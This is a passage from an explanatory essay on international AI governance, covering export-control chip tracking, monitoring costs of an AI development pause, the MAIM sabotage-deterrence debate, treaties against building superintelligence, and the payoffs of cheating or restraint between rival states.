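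American export controls may provide a first large-scale trial of chip tracking. Congress is considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The act would require ways to check that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. In March 2026 an industry association called the act's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

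Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version of the act that lists "periodic" inspections as one option, and objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents such checks as practice for a future AI agreement, although they detect violations but do not stop them. The practice would be one-sided, because the act tracks chips that leave the United States, while foreign governments worried about an American lead would need to see the chips that stay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that these governments may also distrust tracked American chips.

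Checking compliance can become harder even if a treaty's text never changes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later.

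The less time the other side has to react, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In an illustrative scenario, not based on measurements, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, roughly twice as long as the limit with the cheaper monitoring.

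### Ways to avoid relying on a leader's restraint

If a leader never got far ahead, its rivals would not need a promise from it. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to keep the balance of power roughly as it is, such as capping computing power, sharing the best models, or letting each bloc disable much of the other's AI hardware by withholding a license. Caps on computing power would slow a leader, but its algorithms could still improve faster than its rivals'.

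A leader would much prefer to keep its lead and promise not to threaten anyone's survival. Followers have reason to insist on a balance of power early, because they may have little left to bargain with by the time the leader invents something that endangers them. An agreement to preserve the balance would also be a deeper commitment than a promise of restraint, since the leader would give up the advantage itself.

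In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain an AI leader. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance through AI, starting with espionage and hidden tampering and escalating, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes relations among the AI powers. A leader could not easily protect its project, because burying data centers would take years and still leave them open to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks et al. consider a voluntary halt unrealistic because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify it.

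The political scientist Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that the threat is not credible. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to attack, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. Cold War deterrence depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

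Mazarr's first objection is stronger against bombing than against covert sabotage, which needs fewer successes and might go unnoticed. But if sabotage were easy, a leader's promises would be less useful, because a rival that can easily stop the leader will tolerate less risk, as in the signaling model.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He also proposes that they watch those programs closely, keep investing, and make their own societies and data centers harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience over racing or slowing down. Mazarr's case depends on AI advancing through many uneven steps. If a leader pulled ahead suddenly, its rival would find it much harder to keep a promise not to interfere, and resilience built for gradual dangers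 might not be enough.

A third approach is to agree not to build superintelligence at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some research. They think this would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. A longer 2025 version describes penalties that begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and names secret state projects as one way the agreement could fail.

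Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence favor such an agreement. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack before anyone finishes building it. Losing control of it would be disastrous for its makers too. States would therefore prefer that nobody race, and would race only because they fear that others will, a fear that verification could remove.

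Aarne and Petrie estimate when a government would keep such an agreement. A simplified version of their calculation gives the existing balance a value of 100, winning the race 150, losing it 0, and a catastrophe that harms everyone −100. If cheating first brings a 75 percent chance of winning, but a 10 percent risk of catastrophe comes with any race, cheating is worth

0.9 × (0.75 × 150) + 0.1 × (−100) ≈ 91,

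so the government does better to comply. If cheating raised the chance of winning to 90 percent, it would be worth about 112, and the agreement would fail. Much therefore depends on catching a cheater before it builds a large lead. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Today companies train their strongest models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, which makes the distinction harder to draw.

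### Whether restraint rewards rivals

An obvious objection is that a leader who makes sacrifices to reassure its rivals gets nothing in return. Patell and Guest answer that the leader benefits too, because a war to stop its AI program would do it enormous harm even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

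The size of that benefit also limits what the leader should concede. If the leader would lose 500 units in a war and an agreement cut the chance of war from 10 to 4 percent, the agreement would be worth 30 units to it. The leader should accept any set of limits under which it gives up less than that. A rival that knows this will ask for nearly 30, and can demand more by seeming more likely to attack than it is. Patell and Guest recognize that being able to make binding promises could invite such pressure, and want research to focus on mechanisms that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

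Even a promise only to respect other countries' sovereignty could hurt a well-meaning leader. If China invaded Taiwan and the United States struck the mainland in response, a trigger built to detect an American first strike might disable American systems in the middle of the war. American leaders would want an exception for defending allies. But the Trump administration justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as helping another country defend itself, and a later president could use the same exception to justify the kind of attack the promise was supposed to prevent.
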